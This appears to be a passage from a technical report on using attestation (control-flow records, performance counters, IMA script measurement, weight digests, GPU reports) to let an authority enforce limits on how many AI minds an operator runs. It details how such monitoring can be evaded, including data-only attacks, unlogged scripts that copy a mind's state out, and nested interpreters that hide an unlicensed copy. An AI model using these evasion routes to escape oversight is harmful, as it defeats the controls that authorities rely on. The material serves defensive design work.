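A clean report from RunPBA means the processor has recorded no forbidden jump. Cirne and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still be able to call whole functions in the wrong order, because the start of every function is a permitted landing point. In principle, privileged code could also switch off the processor features RunPBA relies on and switch them back on between two reports. The researchers consider this unlikely because programs rarely contain instructions that disable them.

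### HPCCFA: counting instead of recording

Instrumentation runs inside the program it monitors, so an attacker who takes full control of the program may be able to falsify the record. Pott and colleagues avoid this by using performance counters, which processors already have for measuring speed. These count events such as completed instructions, branches and reads from memory.

In HPCCFA, the program runs in one enclave and a checker runs in another. Whenever the program tries to communicate outside its enclave, a trusted monitor stops it, reads the counters and passes the totals to the checker. The program's output stays locked until the checker approves. If a hijacked host program started an extra mind inside its enclave, that mind would have no ordinary way to send out any work unless the checker missed the hijacking. The launch measurement of the program's enclave identifies the checker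 it must use, so a verifier can confirm that the two belong together.

The checker asks whether any legitimate path could have produced the totals. It looks for whole numbers xᵢ, none of them negative, that satisfy

m = p + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

where m is the list of measured totals, p is the contribution of a route without loops, and each vᵢ is the contribution of one pass through a loop. Suppose the route uses 40 instructions and 5 branches, and each pass through its only loop uses 10 instructions and 2 branches. Totals of 70 and 11 fit three passes. Totals of 70 and 10 fit no number of passes, so the checker rejects them.

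With many loops, almost any totals fit some combination. Pott and colleagues tested HPCCFA on a VisionFive 2, a small board with a RISC-V processor that can count only three things at once. HPCCFA caught most changes to the path of a simple greeting program. In a program that signs a message, it caught about three-quarters of the changes if every stretch between two checks counts equally. But nearly all of the program's instructions ran in the stretches where it failed, so the detection rate weighted by instructions was close to zero.

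More frequent checks solved the problem but took much longer. After the team added enough stopping points to raise the number of readings from 30 to 102,619, HPCCFA caught essentially every change they tried. That result depended on 17 counters, most of which they had to simulate. The signing program took 14.4 times as long to run, compared with 2.3 times in the basic version. The program normally runs in less than a second, but checking its readings took a further 23 minutes on a separate Intel server. Pott and colleagues think a better implementation could halve the overhead of taking readings, and that reusing earlier results would cut the checking to about a minute.

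### Small boards and servers

The test platforms explain why a low overhead for one design may say little about another:

| Design | Test platform | Slowdown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-FLAT | Raspberry Pi 2 | A couple of seconds for a syringe pump | Path hash and loop counts |
| BLAST | Raspberry Pi 3 | 67% on average | Hash of the log, or the whole path in compressed form |
| ScaRR | Linux machine with an Intel i7 | Above ReCFA's 42.3% | Hashes of path segments |
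| CFA+ | Arm server with an emulator | 1.5% on average | Recorded violations and current register values |
| RunPBA | Cortex-M85 board; simulated chip for the full system | 1.1% and 4.7% | Whether the processor caught a forbidden jump |
| HPCCFA | VisionFive 2 | 2.3 to 14.4 times the normal running time | The checker's verdict on event counts |

RunPBA and Tiny-CFA are for microcontrollers. C-FLAT, BLAST and HPCCFA have run on single-board computers, which are more powerful than microcontrollers but much less powerful than data-centre servers. Only ScaRR and CFA+ have handled the kind of software that servers run, and only CFA+'s developers tested their design on server hardware.

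None of these teams tested its design inside an AMD or Intel confidential virtual machine. Pott and colleagues believe HPCCFA could work with Intel's TDX, but only Intel can change the software module that would have to read the counters. The designs also track execution only on the main processor, and a host program might well hand much of its work to graphics processors.

ScaRR and CFA+ both trust the kernel. When the operator is the adversary, that assumption is more reasonable on a sealed confidential virtual machine than elsewhere, because the authority has approved the kernel and the launch digest covers it. A bug in that kernel would still let an attacker falsify the records, so the recorder would be safer at the highest privilege level, alongside PS-UIE's monitor.

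A licensing authority that wanted something sooner could copy RunPBA's approach on a server. Recent Intel processors include Control-flow Enforcement Technology, which protects against hijacked jumps and returns. The authority could require the host program to use it, and have the protected monitor permanently mark a register whenever the processor blocks a jump. The next quote would then reveal the attempt even if the operator had since restarted the host program, as long as the virtual machine had kept running.

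## Judging a recorded path and knowing what it misses

A signed record of a program's path is useful only if the authority can tell a good path from a bad one. Ammar and colleagues found that most research on control-flow attestation focuses on producing the record, and either leaves the verifier for future work or gives it only simple checks.

### Lists of hashes and maps of the program

A verifier that relies on path hashes needs a list of acceptable ones. Each independent two-way branch doubles the length of that list, a problem researchers call path explosion. With 20 branches, the list has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 34 megabytes, which is easy to store. With 40 branches, the list would take up about 35 terabytes.

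An unfamiliar hash is also hard to investigate. As Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) point out in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, illegal paths don't appear in the control-flow graph, so the verifier can't use the graph to work out which path produced the hash. In the running example, the verifier can tell from a hash of 705 that something went wrong, but can't tell where.

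A graph is much smaller than a list of paths, since 20 two-way branches have only 40 outgoing edges between them. If the machine sends a full log, the verifier can follow it through the graph:

1. It starts at the program's first block.
2. For each entry in the log, it checks that the graph has an edge from the current block to the recorded destination.
3. At each call, it notes where the function should return. It keeps these addresses in its own list, called a shadow stack.
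4. At each return, it removes the latest address from the shadow stack and compares it with the recorded destination.
5. At the first mismatch, it rejects the run.

The hijacked run through blocks 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5 fails at the step from 4 to 2, so the verifier can trace the attack to the block that refuses requests.

The shadow stack is necessary because a graph alone lets a function return to any place that calls it. Suppose the host program uses one routine to write log entries, and calls it both after refusing a request and while starting a mind. An operator could corrupt the return address during a refusal so that the routine returns to the startup code. The call and the return are both legal edges, but the shadow stack exposes the mismatch because the latest call came from the refusal code. Toffalini and colleagues added a shadow stack to ScaRR's verifier and gave an example of an attack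 that passes the verifier's other two checks.

Some designs save space by listing part of the path and hashing the rest. OAT lists forward jumps and calls but combines all the return addresses into one hash. The verifier can recompute that hash from its shadow stack, so it can detect a return to the wrong address. It can't identify which return was bad or interpret the entries recorded after it, because the program could have gone anywhere from there.

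With a full log, the verifier may even find the bug. Caulfield and colleagues built a tool called SABRE that starts from the forbidden jump, uses the log to find the instruction that overwrote the address, and writes a patch without needing the program's source code. They tested it by planting bugs in benchmark programs for two kinds of microcontroller. Checking a log took at most 35 milliseconds, and finding the faulty instruction took up to about 20 seconds. None of the programs was larger than about 10 kilobytes, so the method may not extend to a host program. If it did, one attempted hijacking would let the authority fix the bug on every licensed machine.

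### Graphs that allow too much

This method depends on an accurate graph, which indirect jumps and calls make hard to draw. Ammar and colleagues describe finding the exact set of destinations for a complex program as an open problem. Tools usually allow too many destinations rather than too few, to avoid false alarms.

*ReCFA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph of this kind to check ordinary Linux programs for which the verifier has no source code. The graph allows an indirect call to reach any function that fits the number of arguments the call supplies. If the host program uses an indirect call to either accept or refuse a request, and 60 functions fit that call, the graph allows all 60, although the developers intended only two.

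Ammar and colleagues cite Control Jujutsu, an attack on the web servers Apache and nginx that exploited this kind of leniency. It worked within overly permissive graphs even when a shadow stack protected the returns. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both versions, and their checker caught them because the chosen functions did not fit the calls. In nginx, for example, it flagged a forbidden call to a function that starts other programs. However, an attacker who knows the rule can look for a function that does fit.

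### What the checker needs

ReCFA's verifier doesn't need a list of acceptable paths, but it does need detailed information about the program. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) list what it requires in *TrustMee*, a design that packages the checking software for each kind of evidence as a separate module:

- the program's disassembly, which is its machine code written out as readable instructions
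- its control-flow graph
- a table of legal destinations for indirect calls
- a table of calls that the program doesn't report, so that the verifier can put them back in the right places.

TrustMee runs each module in a sandbox because a checker must read data that an attacker may have written. In its version of ReCFA, these four items arrive alongside the evidence, so an operator could add the forbidden edge from block 4 to block 2 to the graph it sends. To prevent this, the module reports a hash of each item, and the authority can require those hashes to match the ones for its own versions.

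A more serious weakness is that no hardware signs ReCFA's evidence. An operator could invent a clean log, and the checker would approve it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues have the module report this limitation in its results. They explain how to combine ReCFA's evidence with evidence from Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, but they haven't built this for ReCFA.

Checking can also take longer than running the program. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a compiler ran for 1.5 seconds on its own and about 7 seconds with recording and compression. The verifier then took a minute to check the recording. A physics simulation that ran for 12 seconds took less than 0.02 seconds to check because its path was very repetitive. A host program that applies the same numerical routine repeatedly might also be quick to check.

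Part of that saving comes from dropping, without counting, any sequence of events in a loop that repeats one ReCFA has already recorded. Across the tests, this and a later compression step removed 93% of the events. But if the host program handles requests in a loop, the log could be the same after it starts a twenty-first mind as after the twentieth. An authority that wants to limit how many minds are started would need a design that keeps the count.

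### Legal edges and altered data

Even a perfect graph can't expose an attack that uses only legal edges. In the running example, suppose the overlong name in block 4 changes the stored number of running copies from 20 to 12 instead of overwriting a return address.

The refusal then finishes normally, through blocks 1, 4 and 5. When the next request arrives, the check in block 1 shows fewer than twenty copies running, so the program accepts the request through blocks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the machine now runs twenty-one minds. Both paths are legal, and their hashes, 90 and 811, are on the list of acceptable values.

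Security researchers call this a data-only attack. Ammar and colleagues distinguish between altering a variable, as here, and data-oriented programming, in which an attacker chains many legal steps into a computation of their own. A full log might reveal data-oriented programming because the program takes such an odd route, but at the time of their survey, nobody had demonstrated a verifier that could find complex attacks this way. For the altered count, the authority could write a special rule that if the log shows twenty passes through block 3 and no mind has stopped since, the next request should go to block 4.

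Data-flow attestation is a more general answer. It adds evidence about the data a program used, such as its inputs, so that the verifier can replay the run. A faithful replay of the example would repeat the overflow and follow the same path, so the verifier must also check for writes outside their intended variables.

LiteHAX, OAT and DIALED all extend control-flow attestation in this direction, at different costs:

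- LiteHAX uses a modified processor. As Sha and colleagues describe, it monitors the memory address of every load and store as well as every jump, and reports to the verifier continuously. This doesn't slow the program down, but it requires custom hardware.
- OAT needs only an Arm processor with TrustZone, but it keeps its overhead low by covering just the operations that a developer has marked.
- DIALED is for very simple microcontrollers. It adds instructions to the program, which make it larger and slower.

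The difference between the checks is easiest to see by applying them to the host program:

| Attack | Graph alone | Graph and shadow stack | Replay that also checks writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from block 4 to block 2 | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Return to the wrong caller of a shared routine | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Indirect call to the wrong function, with a fitting number of arguments | Misses | Misses | Detects |
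| Overwritten count of running copies | Misses | Misses | Detects |

Replaying a whole host program would be impractical. If the program made a billion loads and stores a second, recording an 8-byte address for each would produce 8 gigabytes of evidence a second. A replay would also run the mind again, and the authority would need a record of everything the mind had perceived.

A better plan would be to follow OAT and mark only the code that handles licences. That code needs little more than the request and the current count, so the authority could replay it without involving the mind. This would work only if the machine protected the stored count from the rest of the program, because an overflow in unmarked code could otherwise change the count without leaving evidence.

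Some privacy problems remain even if the machine sends only a path. ZEKRA, another design in Sha and colleagues' survey, addresses them with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement true without revealing anything else. The verifier learns that the path was correct without seeing it.

### Evidence that never arrives

Unlike ordinary control-flow attestation, runtime auditing can force a compromised machine to send a log that reveals the compromise, as long as the network eventually works. It does this by keeping control of the machine until the verifier replies.

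ACFA, an auditing design for microcontrollers, sends its log when a timer runs out, the memory reserved for the log fills up, or the program finishes. It then stops the program until the verifier approves the log. If the log shows an attack, the device's trusted part can reset the device, shut it down, or install an update.

*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) presents CARAMEL, a design meant to reduce the time wasted on this waiting. CARAMEL divides the log's memory into two halves. When one half is full, the hardware sends its contents over a connection that other software can't tamper with, while the program keeps running and fills the other half. The program has to wait only if both halves are full and no reply has come.

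They tested CARAMEL on four small programs, including a syringe pump and a temperature sensor, with a delay of 100 milliseconds for a message to reach the verifier and a reply to return. The comparison is with ordinary attestation, which sends its evidence without waiting for a reply:

| Design | Memory for the log | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9–70.9% |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8–41.3% |
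| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5–22.6% |

With 4 kilobytes, CARAMEL also increased the share of time the processor spent on the program itself by 35.6% to 150% compared with ACFA. It used 4.5% more logic elements and 17.2% more registers than the unmodified microcontroller.

A server has far more memory, so network delay should matter less. Even at ScaRR's highest uncompressed rate, a 100-millisecond delay would require a buffer of only about 3 megabytes. The verifier's speed could be a bigger problem. If the machine in Zhang and colleagues' compiler test had needed the verifier's approval before continuing, it would have been idle most of the time.

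Auditing would suit a licensing authority in one respect, because if an operator unplugged the network cable to hide a log, the operator's host program would soon halt. But an ordinary network fault would halt it too, pausing twenty minds that had done nothing wrong. Auditing also can't recall a copy that has already left the machine.

### When the owner is the attacker

Most of these designs are meant to stop outsiders, not the machine's owner. Sha and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the verifier owns the device, adds the recording instructions and installs the program before sending the device out. Under a limit on copies, the operator instead installs the software and chooses the inputs.

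The authority can correct part of this mismatch by compiling the host program itself, checking the launch quote and keeping the recorder at the highest privilege level. Physical attacks are harder to deal with, and both ReCFA and CARAMEL exclude them. An operator who can forge a launch measurement can run a host program whose recorder always reports a legal path.

GuaranTEE, which Sha and colleagues also cover, is closer to the authority's situation because it is meant for clouds that the verifier doesn't trust. It runs the program in one SGX enclave and a checker in another on the same virtual machine. They attest each other at launch, and the checker then reports to the remote verifier. The authority could supply both enclaves and leave the operator to provide only the machine, but the authority would still have to trust the hardware in the operator's building.

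A legal path also doesn't show that the program was the right one to run. An operator could remove the licence check from a second host program and start it on a machine the authority doesn't know about. Every step that program took would be legal under its own graph, and the authority would receive no evidence about it.

Path evidence is still useful because the authority relies on the approved host program to refuse the twenty-first request. On a sealed machine with sound hardware, the operator can't easily replace that program or alter its code, so exploiting a bug in it is one of the few attacks left. A good record of the path can expose many such attempts. It also helps against thieves who hijack the host program to steal a mind, a case where the operator has good reason to cooperate.

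The authority could get much of this protection more easily by requiring developers to write the host program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most of the bugs that these attacks depend on. Mistakes in the program's logic would remain. Ammar and colleagues note that path evidence can reveal these too, but if the graph is derived from faulty code, the faulty paths count as legal. The authority would need to add its own rules, for example that no run may reach block 3 without first passing through block 1.

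## Interpreters that run programs supplied as data

Path evidence covers the host program's own code. But the host program works like an interpreter, so most of what the machine does depends on a file the program reads. Neither the launch hash nor the control-flow graph covers that file. Ordinary scripts cause the same problem on almost every server, and Linux developers have worked on it for years.

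### Scripts missing from the log

A script is a text file of instructions for an interpreter such as Bash or Python. When a user runs a script directly with `./script.sh`, the kernel reads the first line, which names the interpreter, and starts that interpreter. The command `sh script.sh` starts the interpreter and passes it the file's name. Both commands do the same work, but they can leave different entries in IMA's log. The direct command leaves hashes of both the script and the interpreter. The indirect one may leave only the interpreter's hash, because the kernel treats the script like any other text file that a program reads.

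Wang raised this problem on the mailing list for Linux's integrity tools in 2025, alongside the weaknesses in IMA's measured-once rule. IMA could log every file that any program reads, but Wang expected the result to be unmanageable and far too slow. Wang saw the underlying difficulty as telling code from data. A text file's bytes don't determine which it is, because the file becomes code only when a program interprets it as instructions. Wang preferred to have interpreters identify code to IMA through a programming interface.

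Without that, an operator could write a short Python script that sends a mind's saved state to another machine. If the approved image includes Python, the log would contain only the interpreter's hash, which the authority expects.

### The AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag

Linux already had most of such an interface when Wang wrote. Salaün (2024), in *Script execution control*, traces the idea to CLIP OS, a hardened operating system that had used an early version for more than a decade. The current version is a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK, which arrived in Linux 6.14. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page describes how an interpreter should use it:

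1. The interpreter opens the script.
2. It passes the open file to execveat, a system call that normally starts a program, and sets the flag.
3. The kernel applies the checks it would apply before running the file, but doesn't run it.
4. The kernel returns zero if it would have allowed the file to run, and an error otherwise.
5. The interpreter runs the script or refuses.

Passing the open file instead of its name prevents an attacker from substituting a different file between the check and the read.

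The kernel can't enforce the last step, because an interpreter needs no permission to read a text file and act on it. Linux instead provides two settings, which a system's manager can lock, and relies on interpreters to follow them:

| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | What the interpreter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run any script and any typed command (the default) |
| On | Off | Run only scripts that pass the check, but accept typed commands |
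| Off | On | Run any script, but refuse typed commands |
| On | On | Run only scripts that pass the check, and refuse typed commands |

Even with both settings off, the interpreter should make the call and ignore the result. A patch by Zohar (2024), *ima: instantiate the bprm_creds_for_exec() hook*, makes IMA measure a script when an interpreter makes the call, if IMA's policy covers the script. A remote verifier can then find the script's hash in the log even though the interpreter enforced nothing.

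Roberto Sassu, another kernel developer, tried an early version of this hook during the discussion of Salaün's patches, using a copy of Bash with CLIP OS's changes. When Sassu passed Bash a script by name, the script's hash appeared in IMA's log, and Bash refused to run the script after Sassu removed its execute permission. But Bash ran the same file without any check when Sassu redirected it as input with `bash < test.sh`.

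An interpreter could be changed to check redirected input too, since it still comes from an identifiable file. Salaün sees no reliable way to identify the origin of code that another program pipes in or a user types, and recommends that secure systems forbid both. This is awkward for a shell like Bash, because administrators log in and type commands. James Bottomley, another participant, pointed out that shells do very little by themselves and that IMA can still log the programs they start. Python is a more serious risk because a Python script can make any system call directly.

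A script can also change after the check. Linux normally stops anyone from opening a program file for writing while it runs, but it does not protect a script that an interpreter reads. Salaün proposed a way for interpreters to block writes in *Add O_DENY_WRITE* (2025). Christian Brauner, who maintains the relevant part of the kernel, rejected it, arguing that applications should solve the problem and that making arbitrary files unwritable would break other software.

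In the same discussion, Sassu explained that IMA logs a violation if an attacker opens the script for writing after IMA measures it, so the verifier can tell that the interpreter may have read something else. But if the attacker opens it for writing before the measurement and changes it afterwards, IMA logs nothing unusual. Sassu proposed an extra check to close this gap. A sealed machine avoids the problem for any script on its read-only disk.

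### Which interpreters make the call

A second Linux security tool, Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), now supports the flag. IPE blocks code unless it comes from a source that the system's builder trusts, such as a disk protected by a tree of hashes. It suits machines with one fixed job, as a licensed machine would have. Before the change, IPE could apply its policy to an interpreter but not to the scripts that interpreter ran, as Huang (2025) explains in *ipe: add script enforcement mechanism with AT_EXECVE_CHECK*. Wu (2025) submitted Huang's patches in *IPE update for 6.19* on 3 December 2025, and Linus Torvalds merged them into Linux the same day.

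Kernel support is well advanced, but it has no effect until interpreters make the call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page warns that existing interpreters are not covered automatically, and their developers have been slow to add coverage.

On Python's discussion forum, a user proposed the change in *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability*. Someone replied that standard Python was unlikely to include it, because users would expect it to be complete, which the project doesn't have the staff to promise. They suggested building a custom Python with audit hooks, which run a chosen function whenever Python is about to do something sensitive. The user had found a request to add the check to Perl, but no work on Bash.

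*only scripts verified by execveat are allowed to run* (wangyuhang, 2024) adds the check to Bash for openEuler, a Linux distribution. The patched Bash makes the check only when it opens a script by name and the kernel's command line contains `exec_check.bash=1`. AMD's launch digest can cover that command line, so a remote verifier could confirm that the setting was on.

*Script execution control on Linux* (l0kod) lists the changes needed in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Node.js would need to check every file that contains code and obey both settings. Some of the groundwork was also still missing in June 2026, when *add execveat syscall wrapper* (Soss, 2026) proposed giving musl, a small C library, a function for calling execveat.

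A licensing authority doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can leave Python and Bash out of the sealed image, or build its own versions that always make the check. But it can't leave out the host program, and mind files are data by design.

### What the interpreter's hash leaves open

Let I be a measured interpreter and d the data it reads. The machine's behaviour is I(d), the result of running I on d. But the evidence contains only H(I), the interpreter's hash, which is the same for every d. A match therefore narrows the machine's behaviour to the set

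{I(d) : d is any file that I accepts}

For a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, this set includes every computation that the machine has the time and memory to perform.

For example, a toy interpreter might hold a single number, which starts as the user's input. It has three instructions: MUL n multiplies the number by n, ADD n adds n to it, and END prints it and stops. The interpreter's code has four blocks. Block 1 reads the next instruction and leads to block 2, 3 or 4. Block 2 multiplies, block 3 adds, and block 4 prints. Blocks 2 and 3 lead back to block 1.

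Suppose that the interpreter's own hash is 340 and the input is 5. The path hashes below use the toy formula from the account of measured boot, starting from 0:

| Data file | Launch hash | Path | Path hash | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: MUL 2, ADD 3, END | 340 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4 | 902 | 13 |
| B: ADD 3, MUL 2, END | 340 | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 | 462 | 16 |
| C: MUL 4, ADD 1, END | 340 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4 | 902 | 21 |

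All three runs have the same launch hash, and every step follows a legal edge in the interpreter's graph. A verifier that has approved only file A could require A's path hash, 902, which would detect B. It would still accept C, which has the same instructions as A in the same order. C differs only in its numbers, which never affect which block runs next.

### Two minds of the same shape

Swapping one neural network for another is much more like replacing A with C than replacing A with B. In a dense layer, each output depends on all of the layer's inputs:

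yⱼ = f(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)

The weights w and the offsets b come from the mind file, and f is a fixed function. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and a straightforward program does them in the same order whatever the weights are. If two minds have the same number of layers and the same layer sizes, the host program follows the same path for both, apart from small differences that f can cause. A common choice of f replaces negative values with zero, which a compiler may turn into a branch, although most processors can also do it without one.

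Many large language models use different weights for different inputs. Some of their layers are divided into groups of weights called experts, and a small router chooses which experts process each token (a word or part of a word). If the router picks 2 experts out of 8, it has 28 possible choices in each layer, and over 32 such layers there are about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible routes for one token. A record of the routes would soon distinguish two models, provided the verifier knew which experts the licensed model would have used for the same input. But a program can use the router's choice to look up a memory address instead of jumping to different code. The choice then doesn't appear in the control-flow path, and the verifier would need data-flow evidence of the kind LiteHAX collects.

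Variable-length output reveals much less. A language model produces one token at a time until it produces an end marker, so the number of passes through the main loop gives the length of the reply. If replies can have up to 1,000 tokens, the length reveals at most about 10 bits. The verifier also couldn't predict the length without running the licensed mind on the same prompt.

Brain emulators could be the biggest exception. Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. An emulator might test each neuron at every time step and run extra code for those that have spiked, so the path would record every spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at 1,000 time steps a second and one bit per test, the log would grow by about 11 terabytes a second.

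Even such a detailed record might not identify the mind. The same mind produces different spikes whenever it perceives something new, and its connections change as it learns. To know which spikes to expect, the authority would have to replay the licensed mind on the same input. Long-term measures, such as each brain region's average activity, might tell two very different people apart, but would be much less likely to tell the licensed mind from a slightly edited copy.

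The emulator's developers could also remove this evidence entirely, perhaps just to make the program faster, by applying the same arithmetic to every neuron at every step, whether or not it fires. Path evidence can therefore help show that a host program started a mind correctly, but an authority shouldn't rely on it to identify that mind.

### Interpreters inside interpreters

If the evidence also includes a hash of the data file, the verifier knows both I and d. In the toy language, I, d and the user's input determine the output. But a data file can itself be an interpreter. Suppose IMA's log contains the hashes of Python and an approved script, and the script reads a second file, e, and acts on each line. The machine's behaviour is then I(d, e), but the log contains no hash of e.

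When Zohar asked about this while reviewing Salaün's patches, Salaün replied that the check could cover files that a script opens to execute, for example through a Python function meant for opening code. This depends on the script's author, because a script that opens such a file in the ordinary way leaves no entry.

Language models raise the same difficulty even when no one writes code. For a model that follows written instructions, a prompt works as a kind of program, so the same licensed weights could be used to run a tutoring service and later a fraud.

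If an emulated mind's virtual surroundings included a working computer, the mind could run another emulator there and load an unlicensed mind file. The host program would have started only one mind, along a legal path. Each layer of interpretation usually slows a program a lot, so this would be an inefficient way for an operator to hide a copy. A cap on each mind's computing time and memory would limit the hidden copy further.

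### Limiting what a data file can do

A verifier that can't check every data file can approve only interpreters that would be safe with any of them. In the toy language, for example, every program's output for an input x has the form ax + b. The number starts as x, so a is 1 and b is 0. MUL n multiplies both a and b by n, and ADD n adds n to b, so the form never changes. File A calculates 2x + 3, file B calculates 2x + 6, and file C calculates 4x + 1. A verifier that has studied the interpreter's code can conclude from its hash alone that no data file will make it contact another machine, read a disk or interpret a more powerful language.

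A host program could apply the same principle by accepting only a list of numbers for a neural network of fixed shape. Barring bugs, no mind file could then make the host program open a network connection or start another process. However, the host program would still accept any mind of that shape. The restriction would also achieve little if the host program passed the mind's output to other software that ran it as commands.

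WebAssembly is less restrictive. It is a portable format for compiled programs, which run in a sandbox and can use files, networks and other resources only if the surrounding system grants access. Its component model divides an application into parts that interact only through declared functions and data types. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) combines these components with AMD's SEV-SNP so that organisations that don't trust one another can process data together. WebAssembly protects the components from one another, which SEV-SNP alone doesn't do.

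A document called the Commitment Manifest lists the participants, the components, the permitted channels between them, and who may receive which outputs. The system locks the manifest to the virtual machine and includes it in the attestation evidence, so each participant can check the rules before supplying data. Thijsman and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where participants can change the comparable specification by consensus or an administrative vote.

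The overhead depends mainly on how a program uses memory. In tests, programs that read memory in order had negligible overhead, while those that read it out of order took about twice as long. A dense network would probably be closer to the first group, while a brain emulation that follows irregular connections between neurons might be closer to the second.

For a licensing authority, a manifest could make a mind harder to copy by letting the component that runs it exchange messages with customers but giving that component no channel for exporting the mind's state. But the manifest doesn't control what a component calculates, so a component that interprets mind files could still run the wrong one.

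AccTEE, an earlier system that Thijsman and colleagues review, counts the instructions that a WebAssembly program executes inside an SGX enclave and produces an attested log of the resources used. This count might show that a mind is doing far more computation than its licence allows, including computation for a second mind nested inside it.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, proposed attesting a program's properties instead of its hash. They considered existing attestation too static and inexpressive for the variety of software in use. Bechtold (2005), in a post with the same title, summarises the motivation, which is that a verifier should care whether a program behaves maliciously rather than which program it is.

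Haldar and colleagues' method relies on a language-based virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs. It executes code written for an imaginary processor, unlike the virtual machines that cloud providers rent out. The verifier first establishes that the computer started a trusted virtual machine, then relies on that virtual machine for evidence about the program inside. Because the virtual machine works with a program's functions and data types instead of raw bytes, it can check high-level properties, including ones that change as the program runs. They built a prototype and used it for a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing application.

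The virtual machine then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and Java virtual machines are large and complicated. Many also include a just-in-time compiler, which PS-UIE would block by default.

Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. A trusted virtual machine therefore can't always determine in advance whether a program will try to start a twenty-first mind, but it can count the minds as they start and refuse the twenty-first.

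A rule that only the licensed mind may run would be much harder to enforce, because a substitute mind need not do anything forbidden and no particular calculation would reveal the substitution. The authority would have to define the licensed mind by its file and have the trusted virtual machine hash that file before running it.

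## Tying a particular mind file to the evidence

To tell one mind from another, the verifier needs a hash of the mind file as well as a hash of the host program. Before the host program runs a mind file, its loader can hash the file and put the resulting digest in the signed evidence.

An AMD or Intel processor signs whatever the loader puts in the quote's 64 free bytes without examining the mind file, so a loader could be written to report the licensed file's digest while running a different mind. The launch measurement covers the loader's code, so the authority can believe the digest if it has checked that the measurement matches a loader whose source code it has studied.

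### Proprietary model weights

The closest case today is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a trade secret. *Attestable Audit* describes how a customer could check such a model without seeing it:

1. The developer gives the weights to an auditing program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program runs a published test, for example of how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a text. It then produces a signed report with the test score and the weights' digest.
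2. The developer deploys the weights on an open-source server in another confidential virtual machine. The launch measurement and IMA's log cover the server's code.
3. The server hashes the weights it loads and adds the digest to its evidence, either in the quote's free bytes, in a runtime register or in IMA's log.
4. The customer compares the two digests. If they match, the running model is the one that earned the score.

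An authority could license a mind in the same way and keep only its digest, so licensing wouldn't put another copy of the mind in a government office.

The prototype doesn't go this far, since it audits only Python scripts. The design also lets a developer run many audits and show only the flattering ones, so the authority would have to specify the tests itself. *Attestable Audit* cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, so it recommends that the auditing machine be housed by a neutral party with no reason to forge a certificate.

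Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system that hashes weights. It runs language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU), and signs three main kinds of record:

- The model measurement contains the digest of the weights.
- The input commitment contains the digest of a user's private input.
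- The proof of inference ties an output to the model and inputs that produced it.

The third record has the form

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

where π is the model's standing instructions, σ_in and σ_M are the first two records, and y is the output. Anyone who substitutes a different model or input after the fact invalidates the third record.

After the model has run, a measured script hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the result. Calling this record a "proof" overstates its strength, because it is only as reliable as the script and the hardware the script runs on.

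The system hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses the digest for every later query. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds, depending on the model. In one of the system's three applications, the remaining measurement and signing added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. This overhead fell by a factor of about 24 when the system generated its own signing key in protected memory, had the hardware attest to that key once, and used it for all later records.

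### Changes after the startup hash

A digest taken at startup describes the weights at that time. If a server hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, a malicious disk can supply different bytes the second time, as Bohling and colleagues showed for ordinary programs. Duddu and He avoid this problem for users' inputs by hashing the copy already in protected memory. If the data won't fit there, the system checks each piece against the committed digest as it reads it. A loader should check a mind file in the same way.

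The server itself can change the model after startup. A bug might let a crafted request overwrite some of the weights. Many servers can also change a model's behaviour by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model is running. Duddu and He include their adapter in the startup digest, but the digest can't rule out a second adapter being attached later. To rule that out, the authority has to confirm from the source code that the server has no way to attach one. Frequent rehashing isn't a practical substitute when each hash takes a minute.

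### What a GPU's own attestation covers

During use, the weights sit mostly in GPU memory, which the main processor doesn't protect. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can produce their own attestation reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describe an exchange much like the one for a processor's quote, with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of the chip's firmware. Its report identifies the driver and firmware versions, and the verifier compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for those versions.

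These GPU measurements cover firmware and configuration, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also describes. They don't include model weights, so a GPU's report is the same whichever mind it is running. The loader on the main processor still has to supply the weights' digest.

Without the GPU's report, the loader could hash the right mind file and then send it to a device whose memory the operator can read and alter. *PAL\*M* combines the report with an encrypted session that lasts for the whole operation, so the operator can't swap the GPU after the check.

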